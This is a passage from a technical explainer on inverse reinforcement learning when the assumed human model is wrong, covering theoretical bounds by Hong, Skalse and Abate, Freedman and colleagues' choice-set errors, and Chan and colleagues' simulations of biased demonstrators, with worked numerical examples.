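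The bound is tight here partly because the range of θ is narrow. The value of c has to hold across all the values that the learner considers, and the log-likelihood flattens as θ grows, because the model predicts the first action almost every time:

| Values of θ considered | c | Bound on squared error | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0492 | 1.07 | 1 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.0262 | 2.01 | 1 |
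| 1 to 10 | 0.0017 | 31.7 | 1 |

With no upper limit on θ, c would be 0 and there would be no bound. The same flattening occurs when the learner assumes that people almost never make mistakes. If it assumed β = 5, c would be about 0.001 even if θ ranged only from 1 to 2.

### False beliefs and myopia

To use the theorem, a designer has to know how large the divergence is. Hong and colleagues derive two corollaries that bound the divergence for Boltzmann-rational people, one for those with false beliefs about the transition probabilities and one for those who are myopic.

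Both biases change the action values Q(s, a) in the Boltzmann formula. If β = 1 and no action value changes by more than δ, then no log probability changes by more than 2δ, so the divergence is at most 2δ. We still need to find δ.

For myopia, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, that the person discounts at γ and that the model assumes γ̃. Someone who received R_max at every step for ever would value it at R_max / (1 − γ), and the change in any action value is at most the difference between this amount and the same amount calculated with γ̃. The corollary also includes a factor for the number of actions |A|:

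D ≤ 2 |A| R_max |γ − γ̃| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ̃))

This guarantees that the divergence disappears as γ approaches γ̃, but the bound is very large at realistic settings. One of Hong and colleagues' simulated gridworlds has 5 actions, a maximum reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98. If the person discounts at 0.90 instead, the bound on the divergence is 1,200. The learner in that gridworld considers values of θ from 1 to 4, so the squared error can't exceed 9. The theorem gives a tighter limit than that only if c is greater than 267.

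The argument above does not need the factor for the number of actions, and dropping it reduces 1,200 to 240. Most of the slack comes from treating the largest possible change in value as if it altered the person's choices. Heavier discounting lowers the value of every action whose reward lies in the future, but a Boltzmann-rational person responds only to differences in value, so an equal reduction for all of these actions has no effect.

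The theorem's bound can be quite close to the actual error if we calculate the divergence directly. In the street example, a donut next door is worth 4 and a café past the corner is worth θ = 6. The learner assumes a discount of 0.9 and considers values of θ from 3 to 6, but the person is mildly myopic, with a discount of 0.8. The person walks on with probability 0.69, while the learner's model predicts 0.80. The learner therefore infers θ = 5.33, a squared error of 0.44. The divergence is 0.035, which gives a bound of 0.55 on the squared error under the theorem. The corollary would only bound the divergence at 120.

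With the stronger myopia used earlier in this example, a discount of 0.5, the divergence is 0.66 and the squared error is 7.1. The theorem's bound is 10.3, but the range of θ already limits the squared error to 9. The bound is informative only when the human model is already fairly good.

For false beliefs about the transition probabilities, δ is proportional to the largest error in the person's beliefs about any single action, multiplied by R_max / (1 − γ)². One factor of 1 / (1 − γ) appears because a person who is wrong about the next state can misjudge everything that follows from it, and the other because the person repeats the mistake at every later step. At a discount of 0.98, the two factors multiply to 2,500. If a person's beliefs shift half a percentage point of probability from one outcome to another and the maximum reward is 3, this argument shows only that the divergence is below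 about 147, even without a factor for the number of actions.

### When planning breaks concavity

Strong concavity is a reasonable assumption for simple choices. If each action's reward is immediate and linear in θ, the Boltzmann log-likelihood is concave. It is strongly concave over a bounded range of θ if every change in θ alters the difference in reward between at least two actions.

When people plan ahead, the log-likelihood can fail to be concave in θ. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample, a navigation task on a 3 × 3 grid. To see how this can happen, suppose the street also has a bakery worth 3, and someone who reaches the corner can choose between it and the café, worth θ. The corner is then worth whichever is larger, so walking on from the office is worth 0.9 × max(θ, 3), compared with 4 for the donut.

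Suppose the learner sees the person walk on. For any θ below 3, the person would be heading for the bakery, so the probability of walking on stays at 0.21. Once θ passes 3, the probability rises, reaching 0.40 at θ = 4. The log-likelihood is flat and then bends upwards, so it is not concave. On the flat part, the learner cannot tell values of θ apart even with the correct human model, and the theorem gives no bound because no positive c exists.

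Such a bend can appear wherever a person's best plan switches from one goal to another as θ changes, which is common in navigation. The theorem would still hold if c were positive only over a narrower range of θ containing both the true and inferred values, but the learner would have to know that range in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call the assumption "rather opaque" and note that Hong and colleagues leave open whether it usually holds. In simulations and with human demonstrations, Hong and colleagues did test whether the reward error shrinks as the divergence does.

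### A unique reward, in one environment

The theorem also assumes that a single θ fits the behaviour best. This is plausible in the street example, because everything except the value of the café is known. The assumption fails when the reward is not identifiable. For example, if every state has its own unknown reward and the task never ends, adding the same amount to every reward leaves the log-likelihood unchanged, so c is 0 and the inferred reward can be any distance from the true one. Skalse and Abate argue that the reward is not identifiable in most real problems, and their own theory, which drops the assumption, gives more pessimistic results.

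They also object to measuring the error by squared distance. Doubling every reward can produce a large squared distance, even though it leaves the ranking of all policies unchanged. The squared distance between θ = 0.01 and θ = −0.01 is only 0.0004, but in the one-state problem they imply opposite preferences. So a small squared error does not guarantee that the learner has the person's preferences in the right order.

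Whether an error matters also depends on what the learner does with the inferred reward. In the one-state example, a learner that inferred θ = 2 instead of 1 would still choose the first action and lose nothing. If the second action later had a reward of 1.5 instead of 0, the same learner would still choose the first action and lose 0.5 each time. The theorem bounds the distance between two values of θ, using a divergence that covers only the states where the learner watched the person. The theorem does not bound how much reward the learner would lose in a new environment.

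Villin and colleagues give a similar guarantee under a different assumption. They assume that some substitute reward, close to the true one, explains the person's behaviour in every available environment. The loss from acting on the inferred reward is then at most a constant multiple of the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, and the second accounts for the largest shortfall of the person's own behaviour in any of those environments. A wrong rationality coefficient fits the assumption if the error is small enough, because the substitute is the true reward rescaled by the same factor everywhere. The person's shortfall then grows at most with the square of the relative error, so a 10% error in the coefficient contributes a factor of only 0.01.

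When a learner misjudges how myopic a person is, the reward it infers from their behaviour in one street generally predicts their behaviour wrongly in another. In the original street, a learner that assumes a discount of 0.9 infers that the café is worth 3.33 to a person with θ = 6 and a discount of 0.5. It would infer 1.85 if the café were one step further away, and 6, the correct value, if the café were next door.

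## Which wrong human models still give a usable reward

A learner can infer the wrong reward values and still learn which actions a person prefers. In the one-state problem, the learner that assumed the wrong β estimated θ at twice its true value but still ranked the two actions correctly. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count an inferred reward as good enough if it supports the same decisions as the true one.

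### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate allow the reward to be any function R(s, a, s′), so each possible step can have its own value. The human model f and the planner g that the person really uses each map a reward to a policy. With unlimited data, the learner knows the person's policy g(R\*) exactly, where R\* is the true reward, and picks a reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R\*). A wrong model still gives a usable reward if every such R̂ is equivalent to R\*.

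Two rewards are equivalent in a weak sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in a strong sense if they rank all policies in the same order. The weak sense is enough for a learner that can find an optimal policy. Skalse and Abate note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) that a learner can't do this in most complex environments. It then has to compare imperfect policies.

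Formally, f is robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold for all rewards R₁ and R₂:

1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are equivalent.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g are different.

Condition 2 requires that the learner would succeed if its model were correct, which rules out models that give the right answer only because two flaws cancel out. Condition 3 ensures that the learner never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model.

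### What each model leaves open

Suppose the learner in the street example doesn't know how much the person enjoys the walk to the corner. Someone who gets 0 from the walk and 6 from the café values walking on at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Someone who gets 1.8 from the walk and 4 from the café values it at 1.8 + 0.9 × 4, which is also 5.4. The two people behave identically, so no amount of data will separate them. This is an example of *potential shaping*, which moves reward between earlier and later steps:

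R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns any number to each state (2 for the corner in this example, and 0 elsewhere).

Reward can also move between the possible outcomes of one action. If an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, adding 1 to the reward for one and subtracting 1 from the reward for the other leaves the action's average reward unchanged. Skalse and Abate call this *S′-redistribution*. They proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number turns one into the other.

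A Boltzmann-rational person's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so a learner with the correct model recovers the whole ranking, at least for the environment it has observed. The same holds for *maximal causal entropy*, a model in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied choices (α times the entropy of their choice at each step).

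A perfectly optimal policy reveals less, because it shows which actions are best but almost never how the others compare. Similarly, Villin and colleagues exclude deterministic experts from their guarantees because their proofs rely on randomness in the expert's choices to identify the reward.

Skalse and Abate use these facts to find every planner that a given model tolerates. If the model satisfies condition 2, these are exactly the planners that can be written as g(R) = f(t(R)), where t replaces each reward with an equivalent one. So people may depart from what the model predicts for their true reward, as long as they behave exactly as it predicts for some equivalent reward.

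### The three standard models

| Human model | Tolerated if the optimal policies must match | Tolerated if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | Nothing | Nothing |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any planner that gives every action some probability and the best actions the most | A wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some other planners, with no simple description | A wrong α |

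A learner that assumes people are perfectly optimal cannot tolerate any error in that assumption. The model's predictions depend only on which actions are best, so all equivalent rewards lead to the same prediction, and the model cannot account for a person who plans differently. If a person makes the same mistake every time, the learner takes the mistake for a preference.

If we assume a person is Boltzmann-rational, the inferred reward still gives the right optimal policies as long as the person's most likely action in every state is the best one, even if their action probabilities are nothing like the model's. Ranking all policies correctly requires much more. The person must actually be Boltzmann-rational, with a β that may depend on their reward but is the same in every state.

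The causal entropy model falls between the other two. Someone who follows it may choose a suboptimal action most often, because the bonus raises the value of keeping options open. Suppose three cafés past the corner are each worth 4, the same as the donut. Walking on is worth 3.6 after discounting. With α = 1, the choice between three equally good cafés adds log 3 to the value of the corner, so walking on rises to 4.59 and the person does it 64% of the time. A learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that walking on is better than the donut.

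As with a wrong β, the model could fit the behaviour well despite the mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability is consistent with entropy-maximising behaviour for some reward, which need not be the person's own.

### Errors that do and don't matter

A person chooses between three lunches worth 3, 2 and 0. The learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, but the person takes their favourite 60% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The learner infers that the favourite is ahead by log(0.6 / 0.2) = 1.10 and that the other two are tied. It therefore gets the optimal policy right but misses that the second lunch is better than the third. If the favourite sold out, the learner would be indifferent between the lunch worth 2 and the one worth 0.

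If the person were Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, the learner would infer 1.5, 1 and 0, which preserves the ranking. The error in scale is harmless only when the learner infers all the rewards on the same scale. If it already knew that a fourth lunch was worth 1.2, it would rank that lunch above the one worth 2, for which it had inferred a reward of 1.

A learner that underestimates a person's myopia does not infer a usable reward. In the original street, where walking gives no reward, the person had θ = 6 and a discount of 0.5. The learner assumed a discount of 0.9 and valued the café at only 3.33, so it would rank the donut first, although the café is better at a discount of 0.9.

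With a discount of 0.8, the same person usually walks on, and the learner finds the optimal policy. But the 2023 definition requires the learner to succeed for every possible reward. If θ lies between 4.44 and 5, a person who discounts at 0.8 usually takes the donut even though the café is better at 0.9. With a discount of 0.89, this range shrinks to between 4.44 and 4.49, and choosing the donut loses less than 0.05 in discounted reward. The definition counts both cases as failures because it doesn't measure the size of the error.

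Loss aversion shows how the tolerance can depend on the environment. Because a loss-averse person plans perfectly for a distorted reward, the question is whether that reward is equivalent to the true one. When someone chooses once between certain outcomes, it has the same optimal policy, because a larger gain still feels larger and a larger loss still feels worse. Gambles can break this. An even chance of gaining 3 or losing 1 is worth 1 on average, but with c = 3 in Chan and colleagues' formula it feels like

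0.5 × log 4 − 0.5 × 3 × log 2 = −0.35

The person usually declines the gamble, and the learner concludes that it is worth less than nothing.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct reward, but their definition could not test this. Their 2024 paper replaces equivalence with a distance. To compute it, they take each reward and remove everything that potential shaping and S′-redistribution can change, by choosing the smallest of all the rewards that differ from it only in those ways. They then scale the result to length 1. Writing s(R) for this standardised reward, the distance is

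d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in the opposite order. A small distance guarantees that acting on one reward loses only a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies under the other. A large distance means that some choice between policies based on one reward would lose a lot under the other.

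A reward under which all policies are equally good is at a distance of exactly 0.5 from every reward under which some policies are better than others. A learner that inferred nothing would therefore have an error of 0.5. Orthogonal rewards are about 0.71 apart by Skalse and Abate's formula, although they describe 0.5 as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) again characterises every error that the Boltzmann and causal entropy models tolerate, this time allowing the inferred reward to be up to a distance ε from the true one. The person must behave as the model predicts for some reward close to the true one, ignoring changes that preserve the ranking. The permitted difference is sin(2 arcsin ε) times the size of the true reward, measured after removing shaping and redistribution.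 For ε = 0.1, that is about 20%. Skalse and Abate's earlier paper allows about half as much, apparently because it leaves out the factor of ½ in the distance.

### Small changes in behaviour

Skalse and Abate proved that a model that always predicts nearly the right policy is safe only if rewards far apart always lead to policies far apart. More precisely, when the person's policy is within δ of the prediction, the error in the inferred reward is guaranteed to stay within ε only if any two rewards more than ε apart produce policies more than δ apart.

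If any reward function is allowed, no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, meets this condition for any ε below 1 and any δ above 0. The condition fails because of people who are almost indifferent. In the one-state problem with β = 1, someone with θ = 0.01 takes the first action 50.25% of the time, and someone with θ = −0.01 takes it 49.75% of the time. These people have opposite preferences, so their rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, but a bias of half a percentage point makes one look like the other.

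It would help to set a minimum and maximum size for rewards, measured after removing potential shaping and redistribution. A minimum on the original rewards is not enough, because potential shaping can add large numbers that cancel out and leave the person almost as indifferent as before. With both limits, the learner would consider only people who care noticeably which policy they follow, and under the Boltzmann model a small enough change in behaviour could cause only a small error. Without them, the error can reach the maximum on this scale, although the person with θ = 0.01 loses only 0.01 when the learner picks the wrong action.

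### A wrong discount rate or wrong dynamics

The results for a wrong discount rate are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on near-indifference. Suppose the human model gives the same prediction for any two rewards that differ by potential shaping, as all three standard models do, and the person's choice of action affects what happens next in at least one state. Then if the assumed discount differs even slightly from the person's, the model can't guarantee any error bound below 0.5, which is no better than the guarantee for a learner that has inferred nothing. This holds whichever discount the learner later uses to evaluate policies.

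The street shows how a tiny mismatch can do this. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.9 and the person discounts at 0.89. This person loves the walk to the corner, which is worth 178, and dreads the café, which is worth −194. They value walking on at

178 − 0.89 × 194 = 5.34

so they usually walk past the donut, which is worth 4. At a discount of 0.9, walking on is really worth only 3.4. The learner sees the person walk on, infers a value of 5.34, and ranks the two options in the wrong order.

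The two large rewards nearly cancel, so a small change in the discount upsets the balance. If the mismatch were ten times smaller, the rewards would have to be about ten times larger to have the same effect. Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with a similar three-state example, in which the agent can reach the last state directly or through another state.

The threshold is 0.5 because two opposite rewards, at a distance of 1, can lead to the same behaviour. The learner has to give the same answer in both cases, and any answer is at least 0.5 away from one of the two rewards.

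The same threshold applies when either the person or the learner has wrong beliefs about the transition probabilities, even if the mismatch is limited to one action in one state. This requires the human model to give the same prediction for rewards that differ by S′-redistribution, as all three standard models do.

Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid where a person believes the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to take them straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down. One possible reward function gives 1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the same values with the signs reversed, the person behaves identically under both reward functions. But if the floor is not slippery, going right is better under the first and going left is better under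 the second.

Ruling out some rewards in advance can remove these examples. If the reward depends only on the state and action, not on where the person ends up, S′-redistribution can't change it. If only one step in the environment has a reward, the discount doesn't affect which policies are optimal. In both cases, both the true reward and every reward the learner considers must meet the restriction. Assuming only that the true reward is typical doesn't help, because for every true reward, some very different reward produces the same behaviour.

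Economists' estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so in practice the assumed discount rate is likely to differ from a person's actual one. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar theorem holds for hyperbolic discounting, which describes people better than the constant rate in their proofs.

### Why the same model looks both robust and fragile

The 2023 paper calls the Boltzmann model robust to many kinds of error, while the 2024 paper concludes that inference is highly sensitive to small ones. Both are right, because the size of an error does not determine whether it matters. Suppose the model predicts that someone will take the better of two actions 99% of the time, and they take it only 51% of the time. The learner still identifies the better action, even though the prediction was far off. But if the model predicts 50.25% and the person takes the better action 49.75%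 of the time, an error of half a percentage point is enough for the learner to get the preference backwards.

The 2023 theorem covers planners that always make the best action the most likely one, however much they otherwise change the probabilities. The 2024 theorem covers every small change to the probabilities, including those that make the best action only the second most likely. In both papers, a wrong β does no harm, but a wrong discount or wrong dynamics can.

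### Reconciling this with the linear bound

Hong and colleagues proved that the error in the inferred reward parameters θ is at most proportional to the error in the human model, but Skalse and Abate found that even an arbitrarily small model error can be unsafe. Three differences in their assumptions explain most of the disagreement.

Whether a wrong model still gives a usable reward depends partly on how much of the reward the learner already knows. Suppose it knows that the walk to the corner is worth nothing and has to infer only the value of the café. If it assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and the person's is 0.89, it infers a value about 1% too low, and the counterexample with 178 and −194 can't arise. If the learner must infer the values of both the walk and the café, many combinations fit equally well. The strong concavity required by Hong and colleagues' theorem then fails, so the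 theorem gives no bound.

The two theories also measure error differently. For the person who behaves as if θ = −0.01 when θ is really 0.01, Hong and colleagues' theorem limits the squared error to about 0.0005 if the learner considers values between −1 and 1. Skalse and Abate's distance for the same mistake is 1, the largest possible. A wrong β can produce a large squared error but a distance of 0.

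The third difference is between average and worst cases. Hong and colleagues average over one person's behaviour, so rare departures from the model hardly count. Skalse and Abate require one guarantee that covers every reward and every state, and their distance reflects the worst choice between policies that the learner might later face. They also sketch a probabilistic version. If the true reward belongs to some restricted set with 95% probability, and the learner always picks from that set, any guarantee for the set holds with at least 95% probability.

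The linear bound is therefore more relevant when a designer can fix most of the reward in advance and has only a few numbers left to infer. A flexible reward model that can assign any value to any step is closer to Skalse and Abate's setting. A prior that favours modest rewards would make cases like the 178 and −194 unlikely, but the learner would depend on that prior, because behaviour in one environment can't rule them out.

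### When the learner is wrong about the person's options

People can also choose badly because they never noticed a better option. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without seeing the cheaper bag beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both bags will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

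Freedman and colleagues sort errors in the learner's list of the person's options into five classes, each named by a letter and a number. The letter shows whether the best option was available to the person (A) or appeared only on the learner's list (B). The number shows whether the list omits options the person had (1), includes options the person lacked (2), or does both (3). There is no class B1, because a list that only omits options can't contain one the person lacked.

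They tested each class in 24 simulated cases across four grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person demonstrated the best route available to them, and the learner inferred how much the person minded lava and each extra step. Regret is how much worse the learner then performed than a learner with the correct list of options.

| Class | Best option | Learner's list | Mean regret | Typical effect on confidence |
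|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Available to the person | Too short | 0.04 | Too confident |
| A2 | Available to the person | Too long | −0.04 | Not confident enough |
| A3 | Available to the person | Partly different | −0.001 | Too confident |
| B2 | Only on the learner's list | Too long | 0.23 | Not confident enough |
| B3 | Only on the learner's list | Partly different | 2.06 | No clear pattern |

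The A classes did almost no harm on average, which fits Skalse and Abate's result that the Boltzmann model can still give a usable reward when it has the wrong planner, if the person still favours the best action. The median regret was zero in every class. In B3, the standard deviation was 6.4 and the highest regret was 24.7, so a few very bad outcomes account for the high average.

The opposite results for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. It assumes that the person would make the same choice from their own list of options as from the learner's, and that any pair of lists is as likely to occur with the two swapped. Swapping them turns any loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. Individual mistakes can still cause large losses. Real errors are also unlikely to be so symmetrical, because people often overlook options, which makes the learner's list too long more often than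 too short.

In the worst case, the learner concludes the opposite of the truth. Suppose someone who dislikes lava knows only two routes, one crossing 8 squares of lava and the other 9, and takes the one with 8. The learner wrongly believes that the person chose among routes crossing 8, 3 and 1 squares, and so picked the one with the most lava. If it starts out considering rewards of −1 and +1 per lava square equally likely, and assumes β = 1, it becomes 99.9% sure that the person likes lava. If it had known the two actual options, it would have been 73% sure that the person dislikes lava.

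Freedman and colleagues find that this complete reversal, where the person's choice is the worst on the learner's list, can happen only in B3. They suggest giving the learner a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a longer list does not always help. Adding the 9-square route to the learner's list above would turn the example into B2, and the learner would still be 99.7% sure that the person likes lava.

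The paper's one experiment with a realistic bias has the same problem. The simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to assume that a task ends at its goal. The learner's longer list of possible routes also included one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That route was better under the person's true reward, but the learner treated the person's long route through lava as a deliberate choice over it. The learner's regret was 0.67, nearly three times the B2 average in the random trials.

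## Simulated people with known and wrongly modelled biases

The proofs show what a bias or a wrong human model can do, often in problems constructed for the purpose. They don't show how large these effects are in less contrived problems, and researchers have mostly used simulated people to study that.

An experiment with real people would have to set each person's bias and know their true reward, and Chan and colleagues explain why neither is possible. People show a mixture of biases, some probably still undiscovered, and nobody can recruit a volunteer who is optimistic to a chosen degree and otherwise rational. Volunteers could describe their own rewards, but biases may distort those descriptions too. If the experimenters instead infer the rewards from the volunteers' behaviour, they have to assume a human model, which is what they set out to test.

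In a simulation, the experimenter chooses θ, runs a planner with a known bias to produce the behaviour, and checks how much probability the learner gives to that θ. The results apply to real people only as far as real people resemble the planner.

### Small random problems

Chan and colleagues began with 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions. Each action leads to one of two states with random probabilities. Three of the states pay a reward, each with four possible values, so there are 4³ = 64 possible combinations of rewards and the prior's log loss is log 64, or 4.16. Each simulated person had one bias, tested at many strengths, and gave demonstrations of 3, 15 or 30 steps. The learner knew everything except θ and applied Bayes' rule exactly, so any difference in log loss had to come from the behaviour, not from flawed inference.

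With long enough demonstrations, every type of bias except loss aversion (called "prospect bias" in the paper) had at least one setting that gave a lower log loss than perfect rationality. The advantage was largest at 30 steps. But many settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. At 30 steps, the most informative planner was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann-rationality with β = 10.

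These biases are strong. At ω = 3.16, a person facing a 50% chance of an outcome that is better by one unit believes the chance is 96%. Setting n = 0.1 produces the opposite of an illusion of control, because it makes a 90% chance look like 55%, so the person thinks their choice of action matters less than it does. Chan and colleagues don't show that people have biases this strong.

They also report a highly significant difference between the planners, but the test adds little evidence. It compares the best setting of each bias, chosen after seeing the results, and uses more than 800,000 simulated data points, enough to make even a trivial difference significant.

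The rational person's disadvantage comes partly from how the problems are built. Only three states give any reward, so a rational person behaves identically whether those rewards are 1 each or 2 each. An optimist may behave differently in the two cases, because larger rewards distort their beliefs more. A Boltzmann-rational person does behave differently, because they make fewer mistakes when the rewards are larger. Their behaviour can therefore reveal the overall size of the rewards in both cases, which a rational person's behaviour can't do in these problems. Illusion of control must help in some other way, since doubling every reward doesn't change the behaviour of a person with that bias either.

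Only the Boltzmann-rational person in this comparison makes random errors, so the comparison, like the proofs, does not show whether a bias still helps when everyone makes them.

### Why the mistakes are informative

The second environment is a 5 × 5 grid of ice with holes and two rewards, each worth between 0 and 4, which gives 25 combinations. Falling into a hole subtracts 10 from the total reward. A step goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and otherwise slips to one side. The overall results resembled those in the random problems, and the grid also shows where biased people's behaviour is revealing.

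In one layout, the larger reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a detour around a hole, and the smaller reward is worth either 0 or 1. A rational person makes the detour in both cases. A myopic person who plans five steps ahead goes to the smaller reward only if it is worth 1, so their behaviour reveals its value.

Elsewhere on the grid, one reward is worth 4 and the other 1, and the learner has to work out which is which. Next to a hole, the rational person moves away from the danger whichever reward is larger. The optimist underestimates the risk of slipping and heads for the larger reward, so the learner can infer where it is. However, the optimist will also fall into the hole more often.

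As in the one-state problem, noise makes it possible to infer the size of the rewards. With β = 100, a person who values both rewards at 4 behaves more like the rational planner than a person who values both at 1 does.

### Merging into traffic

The third environment is a driving simulator with continuous steering and acceleration. The driver wants to merge into the right lane, where two cars travel at a speed of 0.8, and stay close to a preferred speed of 1.2. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the deviation from that speed, the distance from the centre of a lane and the closeness to other cars. The driver plans a fixed number of steps ahead (the horizon), takes the first action, then plans again. A short horizon makes the driver myopic, and the learner knows the horizon.

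Chan and colleagues inferred the reward in two ways. The first used a Bayesian learner to choose between four possible weights on speed (0.5, 1, 2 and 4). The second, continuous inverse optimal control, searched for the single set of weights that best explained the driving.

| Planning horizon | Log loss (Bayesian) | Cosine similarity to the true weights | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
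| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, the prior's log loss is log 4, or 1.386. Watching the driver with a horizon of 7 lowers it to 1.383, so the learner has found out almost nothing. Watching the driver with a horizon of 3 cuts it in half.

Nearly all the information in the drivers' behaviour seems to come from a single choice between two manoeuvres. At horizons 3 and 5, a driver who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged between the two cars. At horizon 7, everyone merged. If a driver's behaviour divided the four weights into two pairs, the log loss would be log 2, or 0.693. If it separated one weight from the other three, the log loss would be ¾ log 3, or 0.824. These are almost exactly the values at horizons 3 and 5.

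This result depends on how precisely the learner can observe the driving. The simulated drivers make no random errors, so a learner with perfect measurements might use tiny differences in steering to tell the four weights apart, even at horizon 7. Chan and colleagues had to add an artificial observation model, a bell-shaped distribution around the features of each driver's expected route. The log loss shows whether the routes differ by more than this assumed noise.

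The last two columns of the table measure how accurately the reward is inferred and how good the resulting behaviour is. Cosine similarity is 1 when the inferred weights are in the right proportions. Normalised return is 1 for the best possible route and 0 for driving straight ahead at constant speed. From horizon 7 to horizon 3, the similarity rises from 0.350 to 0.999, but the return rises only from 0.856 to 0.939. The return is highest at horizon 5, where the weights are slightly less accurate than at horizon 3.

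Many different weights favour the same manoeuvre, so a learner with badly wrong weights can still merge fairly well, and the far-sighted driver's behaviour reveals little about the weights. Knowing the weights precisely should matter more where different weights favour different manoeuvres, as in the changed worlds that Chan and colleagues constructed for their proofs. The driving experiment used only one merging scenario and did not test this.

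The similarity figures also need caution. Chan and colleagues ran the search for the best weights on only one of the four rewards, and they started it at the true weights because it can get stuck. A similarity of 0.999 therefore shows that the search stayed near the true weights, but it might not have reached them from another starting point. The 0.350 at horizon 7 is harder to attribute to the search method, because the search moved away from the true weights after starting there.

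Even the driver with a horizon of 7 is far from an ideal planner. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so if each planned action lasts one step, this driver looks only 0.7 seconds ahead. All three drivers in the experiment's comparison are short-sighted, and the least short-sighted one serves as the rational person.

### Treating a biased person as noisily rational

So far the learner has known each person's bias. Chan and colleagues then repeated the random problems and the driving task with a learner that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational, with β = 10 in the random problems. This wrong assumption made far more difference than the biases had made when the learner modelled them correctly. In some cases, the log loss was higher than the prior's, so the learner would have done better to ignore the demonstrations.

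In the gridworld, for example, a myopic person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a small reward at the bottom of the grid because the larger one at the top is beyond their horizon. A Boltzmann-rational person would take this route only if the bottom reward were worth nearly as much as the top one, or more. The learner therefore infers that the person doesn't particularly want the top reward, when they never considered it.

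The learner can become very confident in the wrong rewards, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose a reward of 1 is one step away and a reward of 4 is six steps away, and the learner assumes a discount of 0.99. The distant reward is then worth 3.80 at the start. With β = 10, the learner's model gives a person with these rewards less than a one in a trillion chance of choosing the nearer one. If both rewards were worth 1, that probability would be 0.62. After watching a myopic person choose the nearer reward once, the learner therefore favours equal rewards over the true ones by nearly a trillion to one.

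In the gridworld, a learner that never updates its prior has a log loss of log 25, or 3.22, whatever the person does. A learner that updates its prior using a wrong model can have an arbitrarily large loss, because the probability it gives to the truth can get arbitrarily close to zero.

Much of the damage in this example comes from the high β. With β = 1, the same choice would favour equal rewards by only about 9 to 1. The learner would make the same mistake, but would need many more observations to become equally sure of it. So the experiment in the random problems tests a rather strong version of the Boltzmann assumption. A designer who suspects an unknown bias can limit the harm by choosing a lower β, but the learner will then also learn less from people who are close to rational.

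### When the model is only partly wrong

Nobody will know a person's bias exactly, so Chan and colleagues also tested learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength. In many cases, these learners still inferred the reward much better than the learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality.

One group of myopic simulated people counted rewards fully up to a fixed number of steps and ignored everything beyond. Another group discounted all future rewards too heavily. When the learner mistook either kind of myopia for the other, it still did better than it did with the Boltzmann model. Both kinds lead a person to neglect distant rewards, so a learner that assumes either one will at least not treat every neglected reward as unwanted.

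This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about small errors in the discount rate, because the simulated learners selected from only a short list of modest rewards in known places.

Doing better than the Boltzmann model is also a low standard. Chan and colleagues distinguish this from learning more about the reward from a biased person than from a rational one, which they say still requires a precise model of the bias. An approximate model therefore mainly helps avoid the worst errors.

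A deliberately wrong model of the expert can sometimes beat the correct one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated optimal experts with a discount of 0.99 in four types of gridworld, with ten random examples of each. Their learner could assume any lower discount, which it used both to infer the reward and to plan with it. They counted the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's. The discount with the fewest differences was below 0.99 for two inference methods and every amount of data tested.

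Xu and colleagues explain this as a remedy for overfitting. A learner that assumes a long horizon can explain a few observed actions in many ways, most of which give wrong predictions elsewhere. Assuming a shorter horizon leaves fewer explanations. The learner can choose the horizon by setting aside a fifth of the data and picking the discount that best predicts those actions.

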